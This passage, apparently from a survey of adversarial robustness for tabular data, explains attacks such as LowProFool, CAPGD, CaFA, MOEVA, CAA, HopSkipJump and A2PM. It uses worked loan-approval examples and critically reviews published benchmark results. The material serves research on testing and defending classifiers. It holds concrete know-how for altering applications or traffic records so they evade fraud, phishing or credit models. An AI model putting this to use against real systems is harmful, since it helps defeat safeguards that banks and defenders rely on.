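The model refuses the loan with a score of 0.40, so raising the loss means raising the score. Suppose the score rises by a constant 0.00007 for each unit taken off the amount and a constant 0.0004 for each unit taken off the instalment. The attacker changes only these two features. Their scales differ in raw units, so let the step be 600 for the amount and 30 for the instalment.

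| | Amount | Term | Instalment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 12,000 | 24 | 500 | 0.400 |
| After one step | 11,400 | 24 | 470 | 0.454 |
| After repair | 11,400 | 24 | 475 | 0.452 |

The step breaks the constraint instalment = amount / term. Repair sets the instalment to 475, which lowers the score by 0.002. A second step brings the score to 0.506. Repair then lowers it to 0.504, with an amount of 10,800 and an instalment of 450, and the bank approves the loan. If the bank's threshold were 0.505, the second repair would have undone the attack.

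The score also depends on which feature the repair recalculates. If the repair kept the instalment at 470 and set the amount to 470 × 24 = 11,280, the score after the first step would be 0.462 instead of 0.452.

Categories and whole numbers also need rounding. A step of 0.1 changes the one-hot columns for employment type from 1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1, which rounds back to fixed-term. An attack that rounds after every such step therefore never switches the category. If it rounds only at the end, the model scores rows that cannot exist along the way, and the final rounding may reverse the model's decision. Rounding a term of 24.6 months to 25 also changes the instalment, so repair has to come after rounding.

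These attacks need a model with a useful gradient. A decision tree's score is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient there is zero, and tree ensembles need other attacks.

### LowProFool: change what nobody checks

In designing LowProFool (2019), Ballet and colleagues assumed that an expert who reviews a loan application checks a few features closely, such as income, and hardly looks at the rest. The attack therefore tries to flip the decision through features of low importance. (Attacks covered later do the opposite and change the most important features.)

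LowProFool looks for a change r that minimises

L(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖

The first part is the loss for the attacker's target decision t. In the second part, v holds an importance weight for each feature, and ⊙ multiplies each feature's change by its weight. The number λ sets the weight of discretion relative to success. Suppose income has a weight of 0.8 and the term has a weight of 0.1. Moving income by 0.05 of its range then adds 0.04 to the penalty, while moving the term by 0.2 of its range adds 0.02. The penalty therefore favors changing the term, even though the term has to move four times as far.

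The attack takes a fixed number of gradient steps and clips each feature to its range in the data. It returns the row with the smallest weighted change among those that received the wanted decision. Ballet and colleagues approximate the expert's judgement with the absolute correlation between each feature and the label.

They compared LowProFool with DeepFool, an image attack that treats the decision boundary as flat and moves the row straight to the nearest point on it:

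r = −(h / ‖w‖²) · w

Here h is the score minus the threshold and w is the gradient of the score. On the loan row, with amounts scaled to a range of 50,000 and instalments to 2,000, DeepFool lowers the amount by about 1,358 and the instalment by about 12. The score reaches 0.50, but the new instalment is 488, while the contract would require 443 for the lower amount.

The tests used four financial datasets, with 250 test rows and one neural network for each.

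| Dataset | Success, LowProFool | Success, DeepFool | Weighted change, LowProFool | Weighted change, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 94% | 100% | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| Australian credit | 97% | 100% | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Card default | 86% | 100% | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Lending Club loans | 94% | 100% | 0.014 | 0.024 |

LowProFool's weighted changes were 20% to 60% smaller than DeepFool's, but it succeeded somewhat less often. Measured without the weights, its changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's. The smaller weighted changes were to be expected, because LowProFool minimises the weighted change and DeepFool does not take the weights into account. No expert looked at the altered rows. On the Australian data, the average weighted change was about four times the distance between a customer and the most similar other customer, which is hard to call imperceptible.

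FGSM never succeeded on two of the datasets, and its highest success rate was 59%. It was one of the more successful attacks in later tests by He and colleagues, so the setup probably explains at least part of this failure. Ballet and colleagues also limited their test by treating whole numbers as continuous and removing unordered categories from the data, so LowProFool could change the loan amount but not the employment type. LowProFool also has no rule to keep the instalment consistent with that amount.

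### CAPGD: constraints inside the loss

One way to respect inter-feature constraints is to make breaking them costly. Constrained PGD (CPGD), from 2022, subtracts a penalty from the loss for each broken constraint. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), turn it into a stronger attack called Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD). Both attacks use the same translation from constraints to penalties:

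| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a = b | the absolute value of a − b |
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + a tiny number) |
| A and B | penalty of A + penalty of B |
| A or B | the smaller of the two penalties |

The penalty is zero when the row satisfies the constraint and grows with the size of the violation. The loan row after the first step, with its instalment of 470, has a penalty of 5. In the credit dataset the paper uses, a loan must run for 36 or 60 months, and a borrower's open accounts cannot exceed their total accounts. A row with a term of 40 months, 12 open accounts and 10 total accounts has a penalty of min(4, 20) + 2 = 6.

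The attack then tries to raise the combined loss

L′ = L − (sum of all penalties)

The model's loss on the row that scores 0.454 is about 0.6, so a penalty of 5 in a feature's raw units would far outweigh it. The features have to be on comparable scales for the attack to balance fooling the model against obeying the rules.

CPGD rarely succeeded, and Simonetto and colleagues suspected four causes. Its step size shrank on a fixed schedule, it took no account of whether the search was making progress, it did not check the constraints between steps, and it always started from the original row. CAPGD works as follows:

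1. **Two starts.** The attack runs once from the original row and once from a random row within the budget. The second start helps when the search from the original row gets stuck among invalid rows.
2. **Gradient step.** It moves the row in the direction that raises L′ and projects it back within the budget. Call the result z.
3. **Momentum.** It adds three quarters of the move to z and one quarter of the previous move. If the last move lowered the amount by 600 and the new gradient step would lower it by 400, the actual move is 0.75 × 400 + 0.25 × 600 = 450.
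4. **Repair.** For each constraint of the form "feature = formula", it recalculates the feature, as in the loan example. The repaired row may exceed the budget, and the next projection corrects this.
5. **Record.** It keeps the row if L′ is the highest so far.
6. **Adaptive step size.** The first step size is twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the attack halves it if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised L′. It also halves it if the best L′ has not improved and the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint. In a run of ten iterations, the first checkpoints come after about three, five and six.

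Only valid rows within the budget count as successes.

The repair covers only equalities with a single feature on one side, so only the penalties enforce rules such as "open accounts ≤ total accounts". The published algorithm also goes through the constraints only once, in order. Suppose the loan table had a column for the yearly payment, equal to 12 times the instalment, and the rule for that column came before the rule for the instalment. The repair would calculate the yearly payment from the old instalment and then change the instalment, so the two would no longer match.

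Simonetto and colleagues tested CAPGD on four datasets and five types of neural network, with an L2 budget of 0.5. They attacked only the class that an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing pages or refused loans, so the robust accuracies below cover only that class. For the first three datasets, the table shows the least and most robust networks under CAPGD. The table omits LowProFool because it never lowered accuracy by more than 0.3 points.

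| Data | Network | Before attack | CPGD | CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% |
| Phishing addresses | STG | 93.3% | 93.3% | 72.6% |
| Loans | RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% |
| Loans | STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% |
| Intensive care | TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% |
| Intensive care | STG | 77.6% | 77.5% | 65.1% |
| Botnet traffic | TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

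The valid success rate is 99.7% (1 − 0.2 / 68.3) for the RLN loan model but 16% for the STG model trained on the same loans. Across all the tests, CAPGD flipped every row that either older attack flipped, plus 6,597 that neither did.

The size of the gap is partly due to CPGD's settings. All the gradient attacks except LowProFool ran for ten iterations. With these settings, the published formula starts CPGD's step size at a tenth of the budget and shrinks it tenfold at every iteration, so the row can barely move unless the gradient is large. CPGD might have done better with a slower schedule, though it would still lack the repair and the second start.

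Removing CAPGD's adaptive step size raised TabNet's robust accuracy on the intensive-care data from 10.2% to 42.3%, while removing the random start raised it to 17.5%. Removing the repair had almost no effect on the phishing and intensive-care data, but it raised TabNet's robust accuracy on the loan data from 6.3% to 30.4%, probably because the loan data have equality constraints that a gradient step almost never satisfies exactly.

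The botnet result shows that a failed gradient attack is poor evidence of a robust model. CAPGD flipped no predictions on this dataset, which has 756 features and 360 constraints. According to the paper, the attack gets weaker as constraints become more numerous or involve more features. A defender who tested TabNet only with CAPGD would conclude that it is safe, but a search attack called MOEVA reduced its accuracy to 0%. The paper therefore also proposes CAA, which combines the two attacks.

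The budget may also hide the effect of categories. If one-hot columns keep their usual scale of 0 and 1, switching a category changes the input by an L2 distance of 1.41, so a budget of 0.5 rules out every switch.

### CaFA: rules from the data and a solver

CAPGD needs someone to write down the constraints. *CaFA* ("cost-aware, feasible attacks"; Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead mines them from a sample of data that the attacker has. The attacker also knows the whole neural network. After mining the constraints, the attack changes the row with TabPGD, a version of PGD, and then uses a solver to make the row obey them.

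TabPGD scales its steps and limits to each feature's range. In the experiments, each numerical feature could change by at most 1/30 of its range, and each step was a hundredth of that limit. With the ranges assumed for the loan row, this allows changes of up to 1,667 in the amount, 67 in the instalment and two months in the term. The approved application for 10,800 lies within these limits.

TabPGD rounds whole-number features to the nearest integer. For each categorical feature, it adds up the gradients of each one-hot column over all the steps so far and selects the category with the largest total, so the row always contains exactly one category for that feature. Small gradients that consistently point toward "permanent" can therefore switch the contract eventually. The limit of 1/30 applies only to ordered features, so it does not block the switch.

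Since TabPGD may still change most of the row, an extension called CWL0 runs it repeatedly. After each run, it scores every feature by

(gradient × change) / range

and freezes the feature with the lowest score at its original value. It stops when the attack no longer improves, or after 30 runs in the experiments. On the phishing data, which have ten features, successful attacks changed 3.1 features on average with CWL0 and 5.5 without it.

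The mined rules are denial constraints, which forbid certain combinations of conditions on a pair of rows. For loans, one might read:

not (same term, and x has the larger amount, and x has the smaller instalment)

To check an altered row, CaFA uses it as x and compares it with a stored training row. The unrepaired row, with an amount of 11,400 and an instalment of 470, passes against a stored 24-month loan of 11,000 with an instalment of 458, because both of its values are larger. It fails against a loan of 11,300 with an instalment of 471, because its amount is larger but its instalment is smaller. These rules compare values but do no arithmetic, so they can only approximate "instalment = amount / term".

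A rule may be broken by up to 1% of the training data, so that a few bad records do not eliminate a useful one. Ben-Tov and colleagues then rank the rules and keep the best. They measure a set of rules by how many genuine test rows it accepts and how many deliberately broken rows it rejects. They made the broken rows by violating four known rules, such as that a client nobody contacted in the last campaign cannot have a recorded outcome for it. The results for a bank marketing dataset were:

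| Set of rules | Genuine rows accepted | Broken rows rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 denial constraints | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 denial constraints | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 7,000 denial constraints, 500 stored rows each | 14.4% | 100% |
| 51,000 rules from an older method (Valiant's algorithm) | 99.1% | 7.9% |

They chose the set of 5,000, the best compromise of the four, but it still rejects more than a tenth of genuine customers as impossible and accepts a quarter of the broken rows.

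After TabPGD has flipped the decision, the Z3 solver looks for a nearby row that satisfies all the rules. It frees a few features, starting with those the rules restrict least, and keeps the rest fixed. A binary search finds the smallest number of features to free, up to half of them. The new row must also respect types, ranges and the cost limit, but this step doesn't check the model's output, so the decision may flip back.

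On the phishing data, projection raised the share of TabPGD's rows that obeyed the rules from 19% to 88%, but lowered the share that fooled the network from nearly 100% to 79%. The share that did both, which the paper calls feasible success, rose from 19% to 67%. The table gives feasible success against a standard neural network on all three datasets. MoEvA2 is the search attack that Simonetto and colleagues call MOEVA.

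| Attack | Phishing | Bank marketing | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaFA without CWL0 | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| CaFA with CWL0 | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |
| PGD, then projection | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
| CPGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| MoEvA2 | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |

CaFA scores highest in every comparison. In the paper, feasible success is a share of all test rows, including those the network already misclassified. On the bank data, the network misclassifies 11% of rows and about 88% of genuine rows satisfy the rules, so an attack that returned every row unchanged could score nearly 10%. CPGD's 10.9% and MoEvA2's 8.8% may therefore include few real successes, and none of the figures in the table is a valid success rate as defined earlier.

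The choice of rules affects the result more than the choice of attack. With the same network and bank data, CaFA's feasible success with CWL0 rose from 27% to 88% when Ben-Tov and colleagues replaced the denial constraints with the rules from Valiant's algorithm. These weaker rules accept nearly all broken rows, so the 88% figure is a poor measure of how many attacks would work in practice.

To test this directly, they took 11 phishing pages from a public archive and tried to build by hand the real page that each altered row described. Using CaFA's rows, they fooled their own detector with up to 55% of the pages. CaFA did no better with the mined rules than with CWL0 alone. The rules did not capture subtle relations between the proportions of different kinds of links. Changing fewer features helped, because there was less to build and there were fewer relations to break.

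*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses CaFA on the same three datasets to test kernel machines, which classify a row by its similarity to training rows.

An earlier attack by Mathov and colleagues learns the relations between features instead of requiring them as written rules. It uses a trained encoder, a model that turns a row of numerical and categorical values into a point in a continuous space, where small steps make sense even for categories. Rows with normal combinations of values should lie close together in that space. The attack also limits how many features change. Later papers classify it differently: Ben-Tov and colleagues list it as a black-box attack that handles relations between features, He and colleagues describe it as white-box, and Simonetto and colleagues state that it does not support such relations. Whether it supports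 them depends partly on the definition of support, since an encoder can make a consistent instalment more likely but cannot guarantee one.

### TabAttackBench: how image attacks perform on tables

TabAttackBench is the benchmark by He and colleagues, and TabPGD is one stage of CaFA. Neither work introduces an algorithm called TabAttack. The benchmark tests FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), which minimises the distance from the original row plus a term that rewards misclassification. The targets are logistic regression, a standard neural network and two transformers, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. Three of the eleven datasets include categorical features, and the other eight are purely numerical.

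FGSM, BIM and PGD were the most successful on most datasets. On the numerical data, the single step of FGSM often did about as well as the ten steps of BIM and PGD. This is expected for logistic regression, because the gradient always has the same signs, so ten steps of ε/10 lead to the same row as one step of ε. Apart from clipping, each row's score before conversion to a probability also moves by the same amount, ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Many rows can therefore cross the boundary at nearly the same ε, and He and colleagues did find sudden jumps in success against this model. The transformers usually needed larger changes.

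C&W's success rate varied widely. It was nearly 100% against three of the four models on an electricity dataset, but elsewhere it was sometimes barely higher than that of random noise. The attack ran only ten optimisation steps in each of ten rounds, which may have been too few.

The more successful attacks also moved the rows much further. On Adult, the results were:

| Attack | Mean L2 distance | Outliers among altered rows |
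|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.00 to 0.13 | 14% to 34% |
| DeepFool | 0.30 to 0.41 | 20% to 46% |
| FGSM, BIM and PGD | mostly 0.64 to 1.96, up to 4.42 for PGD | about 100% |

The ranges cover the four models. An outlier here is a row whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds a statistical threshold. These results suggest that an attacker has to choose between changing the model's predictions on many rows and keeping those rows from becoming outliers. DeepFool falls somewhere in between.

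The trade-off is probably real, but the numbers are skewed at both ends, which makes it look larger than it is. C&W's averages again include failed attacks. He and colleagues describe its proximity as exceptional against logistic regression on the phoneme dataset, where it returned the rows unchanged.

In these comparisons, PGD was allowed to change each feature by at most 0.3, but the benchmark reports distances too large for that limit. The breast cancer data has 30 features, so the largest possible L2 distance is 0.3 × √30 = 1.64, but the reported distance is 2.11. On phoneme, which has five features, the maximum is 0.67 and the reported distance is 1.27. PGD must have exceeded the limit in these runs, so the results don't show how far it would move a row if it stayed within the limit.

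The treatment of categories is doubtful too. Against the neural networks, FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and C&W changed almost no categorical columns. PGD changed about half of them, and He and colleagues credit it with navigating the categories. But Adult's 99 one-hot columns encode only eight features, so a valid row can differ from the original in at most 16 of those columns, two per feature. If the benchmark counts encoded columns, as its feature totals suggest, most of PGD's rows describe people who have several values, or fractions of values, for the same category. None of the five attacks corrects invalid rows, and the benchmark can count a row as a success even if it violates constraints.

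## Attacks by search, queries and learned generators

Search attacks propose altered rows, score them with the model, and build the next proposals from the most promising ones. Unlike gradient attacks, they don't need the model's parameters or a score that changes smoothly with the input. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a search attack called MOEVA alongside CPGD.

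### How MOEVA breeds altered rows

MOEVA is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of versions of one row, combines and randomly changes them, and discards the worst. It judges each version by three numbers, all of which it tries to lower:

- g₁ is the model's score for the class that the attacker wants to escape.
- g₂ is the distance from the original row.
- g₃ is the sum of the penalties for broken constraints, the same penalties that CPGD subtracts from its loss.

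A version succeeds if g₁ is low enough to change the decision, g₂ is within the budget and g₃ is zero.

MOEVA checks whether one version dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on all three numbers and better on at least one. This avoids choosing a weight for each number, which adding them together would require. The table shows five versions of the loan row, all with a 24-month term. The scores use the same invented slopes as before, and the refusal score is 1 minus the approval score. Distances and penalties are calculated from scaled features.

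| Version | Amount | Instalment | Refusal score | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original) | 12,000 | 500 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 11,400 | 475 | 0.548 | 0.017 | 0 |
| C | 10,800 | 450 | 0.496 | 0.035 | 0 |
| D | 10,800 | 500 | 0.516 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| E | 12,000 | 450 | 0.580 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Only C gets the loan. B dominates E because it is better on all three numbers. None of the first four dominates another. For example, D breaks the instalment rule, but it is closer to the original than C and has a lower refusal score than B.

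The algorithm works as follows:

1. **Start.** The first population consists of copies of the original row. Simonetto and colleagues found that copies worked better than random rows, because the original already satisfies the constraints.
2. **Parents.** Versions compete in pairs, and the dominant one becomes a parent. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix picks parents at random instead.)
3. **Crossover.** Each child takes a stretch of neighbouring columns from one parent and the remaining columns from the other.
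4. **Mutation.** The algorithm randomly alters some of the child's features. It leaves immutable features alone and keeps the others within their ranges.
5. **Survival.** The children join the population, and the algorithm sorts everyone into fronts. Versions that nothing dominates, such as A to D, form the first front. The algorithm keeps whole fronts until the next one no longer fits, then fills the remaining places with versions that strike different balances between the three numbers.

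Crossover preserves rules on single features because children inherit their parents' values, but it can break rules that link features. The paper uses inheritance to explain why crossover preserves the constraints, without making this distinction. For example, a child that takes its amount from C and everything else from A is version D, which breaks the instalment rule.

In their later tests, Simonetto and colleagues ran MOEVA for 100 generations with 100 children each. If the software stores the scores of surviving versions, each generation takes 100 queries, so a full run takes 10,000 queries for a single row. A bank can easily do this to test its own model, but it would notice an applicant who submitted 10,000 versions of one application. MOEVA also needs the model's scores, not just its labels, and a written list of constraints.

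### What the search finds

The first tests of MOEVA used loan data with a realistic instalment formula:

instalment = amount × r(1 + r)^term / ((1 + r)^term − 1)

Here r is the interest rate per month. At 1% a month, the instalment on the loan row would be 565 instead of 500.

Against neural networks, MOEVA found valid altered rows for 97.5% of the loans it attacked and 100% of the botnet records, compared with 9.9% and 0% for CPGD. Simonetto and colleagues also tried running ordinary PGD and then repairing its rows with a solver. This never worked, because the solver either found no valid row within the budget or found one that no longer fooled the network.

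MOEVA also works on random forests, which have no useful gradient. Its success rates there were lower, at 41.5% on loans, 39.3% on malware, 31.9% on phishing pages and 5.4% on botnet traffic. For every program in the malware data, MOEVA found a version that fooled the forest and a version that satisfied the constraints, but it found a single version that did both for only 39.3% of them. The search starts from copies of the original, which already satisfy the constraints, so the 100% constraint rate alone is little evidence of success.

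The same paper proposes a defence that adds new columns to the data so that the attacker has more constraints to satisfy. Each new column is 1 if exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average, and 0 otherwise. The defender chooses each pair from the most important features the attacker can change, measuring importance with approximate SHAP values. With this defence, MOEVA's success rate against the neural networks fell from 97.5% to 80.4% on loans and from 100% to 0% on botnet traffic.

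These results probably overstate the protection. An attacker who knows the rule can calculate the new column from the other features, and in a real system the bank's software would fill it in. A repair step like the one in CAPGD would satisfy the rule automatically. The defence may therefore depend on a weakness of MOEVA, which has to find the right value by random changes.

### CAA: the fast attack first

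The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on the rows the model classifies correctly, then runs MOEVA only on those where CAPGD failed. The table shows Simonetto and colleagues' results for the attacked class, with accuracies in percent and times in seconds.

| Data | Network | Before attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | MOEVA time | CAA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 75 | 17 |
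| Phishing | RLN | 94.4 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 10.8 | 74 | 19 |
| Phishing | VIME | 92.5 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 70 | 51 |
| Phishing | STG | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 90 | 73 |
| Phishing | TabNet | 93.4 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 11.0 | 165 | 58 |
| Loans | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 124 | 83 |
| Loans | RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 50 | 10 |
| Loans | VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 49 | 13 |
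| Loans | STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 60 | 57 |
| Loans | TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 68 | 23 |
| Botnet | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 98 | 110 |
| Botnet | RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 98 | 112 |
| Botnet | VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 107 | 116 |
| Botnet | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 105 | 119 |
| Botnet | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 157 | 182 |
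| Intensive care | TabTransformer | 75.5 | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 65 | 49 |
| Intensive care | RLN | 77.5 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 52 | 49 |
| Intensive care | VIME | 72.3 | 51.4 | 59.4 | 50.3 | 48 | 41 |
| Intensive care | STG | 77.6 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 | 64 | 59 |
| Intensive care | TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 77 | 25 |

CAPGD took between one and nine seconds. It was about 11 to 75 times faster than MOEVA across the 20 cases, and less than 25 times faster in most of them. The paper describes it as 75 times faster, which is the best case.

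The paper also credits MOEVA with the highest success rate. Across all tests, MOEVA flipped 953 rows that neither CAPGD nor the cost-based graph search flipped, and CAPGD flipped 477 that neither of the other two did. But CAPGD left the lower robust accuracy in 10 of the 20 cases, including all five on the intensive care data, and MOEVA in eight. MOEVA's clearest advantage is on the botnet data, where CAPGD never succeeds. A tester who can run only one attack should therefore check the dataset's constraints before choosing.

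CAA was at best five times faster than MOEVA, on the RLN loan network, where CAPGD left almost nothing for MOEVA to do. On the botnet data, running CAPGD didn't help, and CAA took up to 16% longer than MOEVA alone. The graph search beat CAA only once, by 0.6 points on the STG loan network. Against TabNet on the intensive care data, the graph search took almost three hours, while CAA took 25 seconds.

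The limit of 100 generations makes some networks look safer than they are. On the botnet data, RLN's robust accuracy fell from 94.0% at 100 generations to 24.1% at 200 and zero at 1,000. VIME's fell from 40.8% to 6.0% and then to 0.2%.

A longer search can also make an attack less successful. Against TabTransformer on the loan data, robust accuracy rose from 7.9% to 10.5% when MOEVA ran for 1,000 generations instead of 100. Simonetto and colleagues explain that when too many versions are non-dominated, the algorithm has to discard some, including some successful attacks. With a population ten times as large, success kept rising over the generations, but the run took 3.4 times as long. Saving every successful version separately would be simpler.

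CAA could also do worse with a larger distance budget. It left the STG loan network with a robust accuracy of 38.5% at a budget of 1 but 48.9% at a budget of 5. Every row allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so the attack must have missed rows it could have used.

On the botnet dataset, the STG and TabTransformer networks lost almost no accuracy even after 1,000 generations. Two of the dataset's 360 constraints involve 90 features each, because they require two ways of counting the total packets to agree. Most of the others are simple comparisons, such as a minimum not exceeding a maximum. The constraints don't fully explain the result, since STG's accuracy stayed at 95.3% in every test that enforced only some of them. STG networks learn to ignore some features, and this one may rely on features that the attacker cannot change.

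### What adversarial training gains and costs

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy used CAA to test more than 200 neural networks on five use cases. Four are the datasets in the table above, and the fifth is malware detection with 24,222 features. They trained each type of network with and without adversarial training, and with and without synthetic data.

The benchmark's main results give accuracy only on the class an attacker would want to escape. They are easy to misread because a network that labels every page as phishing would score 100% both before and after an attack. The appendix gives accuracy on the whole test set. The table below compares standard and adversarial training, both without synthetic data, on the two measures.

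| Data | Network | Robust accuracy in the attacked class | Ordinary accuracy on all test rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 8.9% → 56.7% | 94.0% → 93.1% |
| Phishing | RLN | 10.8% → 56.2% | 94.5% → 93.3% |
| Phishing | STG | 58.0% → 90.0% | 92.0% → 86.2% |
| Phishing | TabNet | 11.0% → 91.8% | 94.6% → 70.0% |
| Loans | TabTransformer | 7.9% → 70.3% | 63.3% → 59.0% |
| Loans | RLN | 0.0% → 63.0% | 64.1% → 62.8% |
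| Loans | VIME | 2.4% → 10.4% | 64.5% → 65.1% |
| Loans | STG | 53.6% → 12.1% | 64.6% → 78.8% |
| Intensive care | RLN | 60.9% → 66.6% | 79.6% → 78.9% |
| Intensive care | TabNet | 5.3% → 58.4% | 77.7% → 10.4% |

Adversarial training raised RLN's robust accuracy by 45 points on the phishing dataset and 63 on the loan dataset, and lowered its ordinary accuracy by only about one point on each. After adversarial training, TabNet has the highest robust accuracy on phishing, but it labels about 59% of legitimate pages as phishing. On the intensive care dataset, it predicts that nearly every patient will die, and about 10% of those predictions are correct.

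In contrast, the STG loan network's ordinary accuracy rose after adversarial training, because about 80% of borrowers in the data repay and a network that approves nearly everyone is therefore usually right. The trained network identified only 17% of the loans that went bad.

The synthetic data came from five generative models and from CutMix, which makes a new row by combining half the features of one row with half the features of another row from the same class. No method was best in all 20 combinations of dataset and network, but the simple CutMix was best in 7. On the loan data, it raised the adversarially trained VIME network's robust accuracy from 10.4% to 52.9% and its ordinary accuracy from 65.1% to 68.2%. On the phishing data, it lowered TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 56.7% to 40.3%.

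Some of the highest robust accuracies come from networks that no longer work. In their paper on CAA, Simonetto and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 100% for three intensive-care networks trained on attacked rows and on synthetic rows from a generator called CTGAN. The ordinary accuracy of these networks is 9.0%, according to the TabularBench appendix, because they predict death for every patient. TabularBench leaves such networks out of its main charts.

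The same problem affects the benchmark's finding that ordinary and robust accuracy are correlated after adversarial training. On loans, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.76. Both measures cover only the attacked class, so a network that readily refuses loans scores well on both, which could account for part of the correlation.

TabularBench gives strong evidence that attacks must account for constraints. When the attack ignored them, the standard TabTransformer network had 82.5% robust accuracy on phishing, because most of the altered rows were invalid and did not count. With the constraints built into the attack, robust accuracy was 8.9%.

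On the malware data, every network kept a robust accuracy above 90%, with or without adversarial training. CAA took 936 to 4,008 seconds per network, compared with at most 182 seconds on the other datasets. These networks may be robust, but 100 generations may also be too few to search 24,222 features.

### Attacks that see only labels

A bank's customers usually learn the decision but not the model's score. Decision-based attacks need only the decision. They start from a row that already gets the decision the attacker wants, however different it is from the original row, and move it toward the original.

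The Boundary attack, published by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge in 2018, does this with a random walk. Each time, it takes a small random step to the side and a small step toward the original row. If the model still gives the decision the attacker wants, the attack keeps the new row; otherwise it tries another step. The row gradually moves along the decision boundary to a point close to the original.

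HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, uses its queries more systematically. It first finds the boundary by repeated halving. Suppose the bank refuses the loan of 12,000 but would approve 8,000 over the same 24 months. Five queries narrow down the boundary:

| Amount submitted | Instalment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 417 | approved |
| 11,000 | 458 | refused |
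| 10,500 | 438 | approved |
| 10,750 | 448 | approved |
| 10,875 | 453 | refused |

The boundary lies between 10,750 and 10,875. From there, the attack submits many rows that each differ slightly in a random direction u, and estimates the gradient's direction from the labels:

direction ≈ average of s · u, where s = +1 for approved and −1 for refused

It then takes a step in this direction, returns to the boundary by binary search, and repeats. The attack uses labels in place of the gradient that a white-box attacker would calculate, but it needs many queries to do so.

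Halving preserves the instalment rule here only because the term stays the same. Suppose the approved row is instead 12,000 over 48 months, with an instalment of 250. The midpoint between it and the original is 12,000 over 36 months with an instalment of 375, but the correct instalment is 333. If the approved applicant has a permanent contract, the midpoint is also half permanent and half fixed-term.

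Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues adapted such attacks to fraud detection in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021). Their version leaves fixed features unchanged and restores valid data types. It also uses the fraud model's own decision threshold, which is often not 0.5 because fraud is rare. It weights the distance so that changes to features that human inspectors check count more. This weighting resembles LowProFool's, but the attacker doesn't need a gradient. In their comparison of attacks, Simonetto and colleagues list this method as handling categories and whole numbers but not relations between features.

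In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) measured how much simple validity rules weaken attacks designed for images. They attacked a CatBoost tree ensemble that classifies network connections, using 1,000 rows and four features: two numbers, the protocol and the connection state. After the attack finishes, their constrained versions round integer features to whole numbers and keep only one category per categorical feature. ZOO estimates the gradient from small changes in the score. A2PM, designed for tabular data, follows patterns described below.

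| Attack | Predictions changed, original version | Predictions changed, constrained version | Malicious rows classified as harmless, constrained version | Time, constrained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 68.8% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 422 s |
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% | 48.3% | 196 s |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | none | 2 s |
| A2PM | no separate version | 89.2% | 84.5% | 0.17 s |

The fourth column comes from separate runs in which each attack targeted the harmless class. ZOO failed completely, as expected when small changes do not affect a tree ensemble's score.

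The original HopSkipJump attack wrote values of up to 247,739 into connection-state columns that can only hold 0 or 1, so its 81.8% result is not a useful measure of risk. The Boundary attack lost most of its success under the constraints, probably because the rows it produces lie just past the decision boundary, where rounding can easily push them back. Applying the constraints during the search, which Silva and colleagues suggest for future work, might recover some of that success.

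Silva and colleagues also reduce an attack's score when its rows lie too far from the originals. The limit is 2 for each categorical feature plus the medians of the numerical features, about 4.03 in this test. Switching one category counts as a distance of 2, so an attack can change both the protocol and the connection state without a penalty. They do not check whether a malicious connection would still work after both changes, and they enforce no rules between features.

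### Patterns and greedy searches

A2PM (Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method) learns how each class of rows varies and makes changes that follow the same patterns. It moves a number by a random share of the range seen in the row's class. Silva and colleagues set this share between 0.1% and 20%. For categories, it switches to a combination of values it has seen in that class. In the loan data, it could change a fixed-term contract to a permanent one together with the job title, provided some applicant in the class had both. This avoids impossible combinations of categories, but a random change to the amount would still break the instalment rule.

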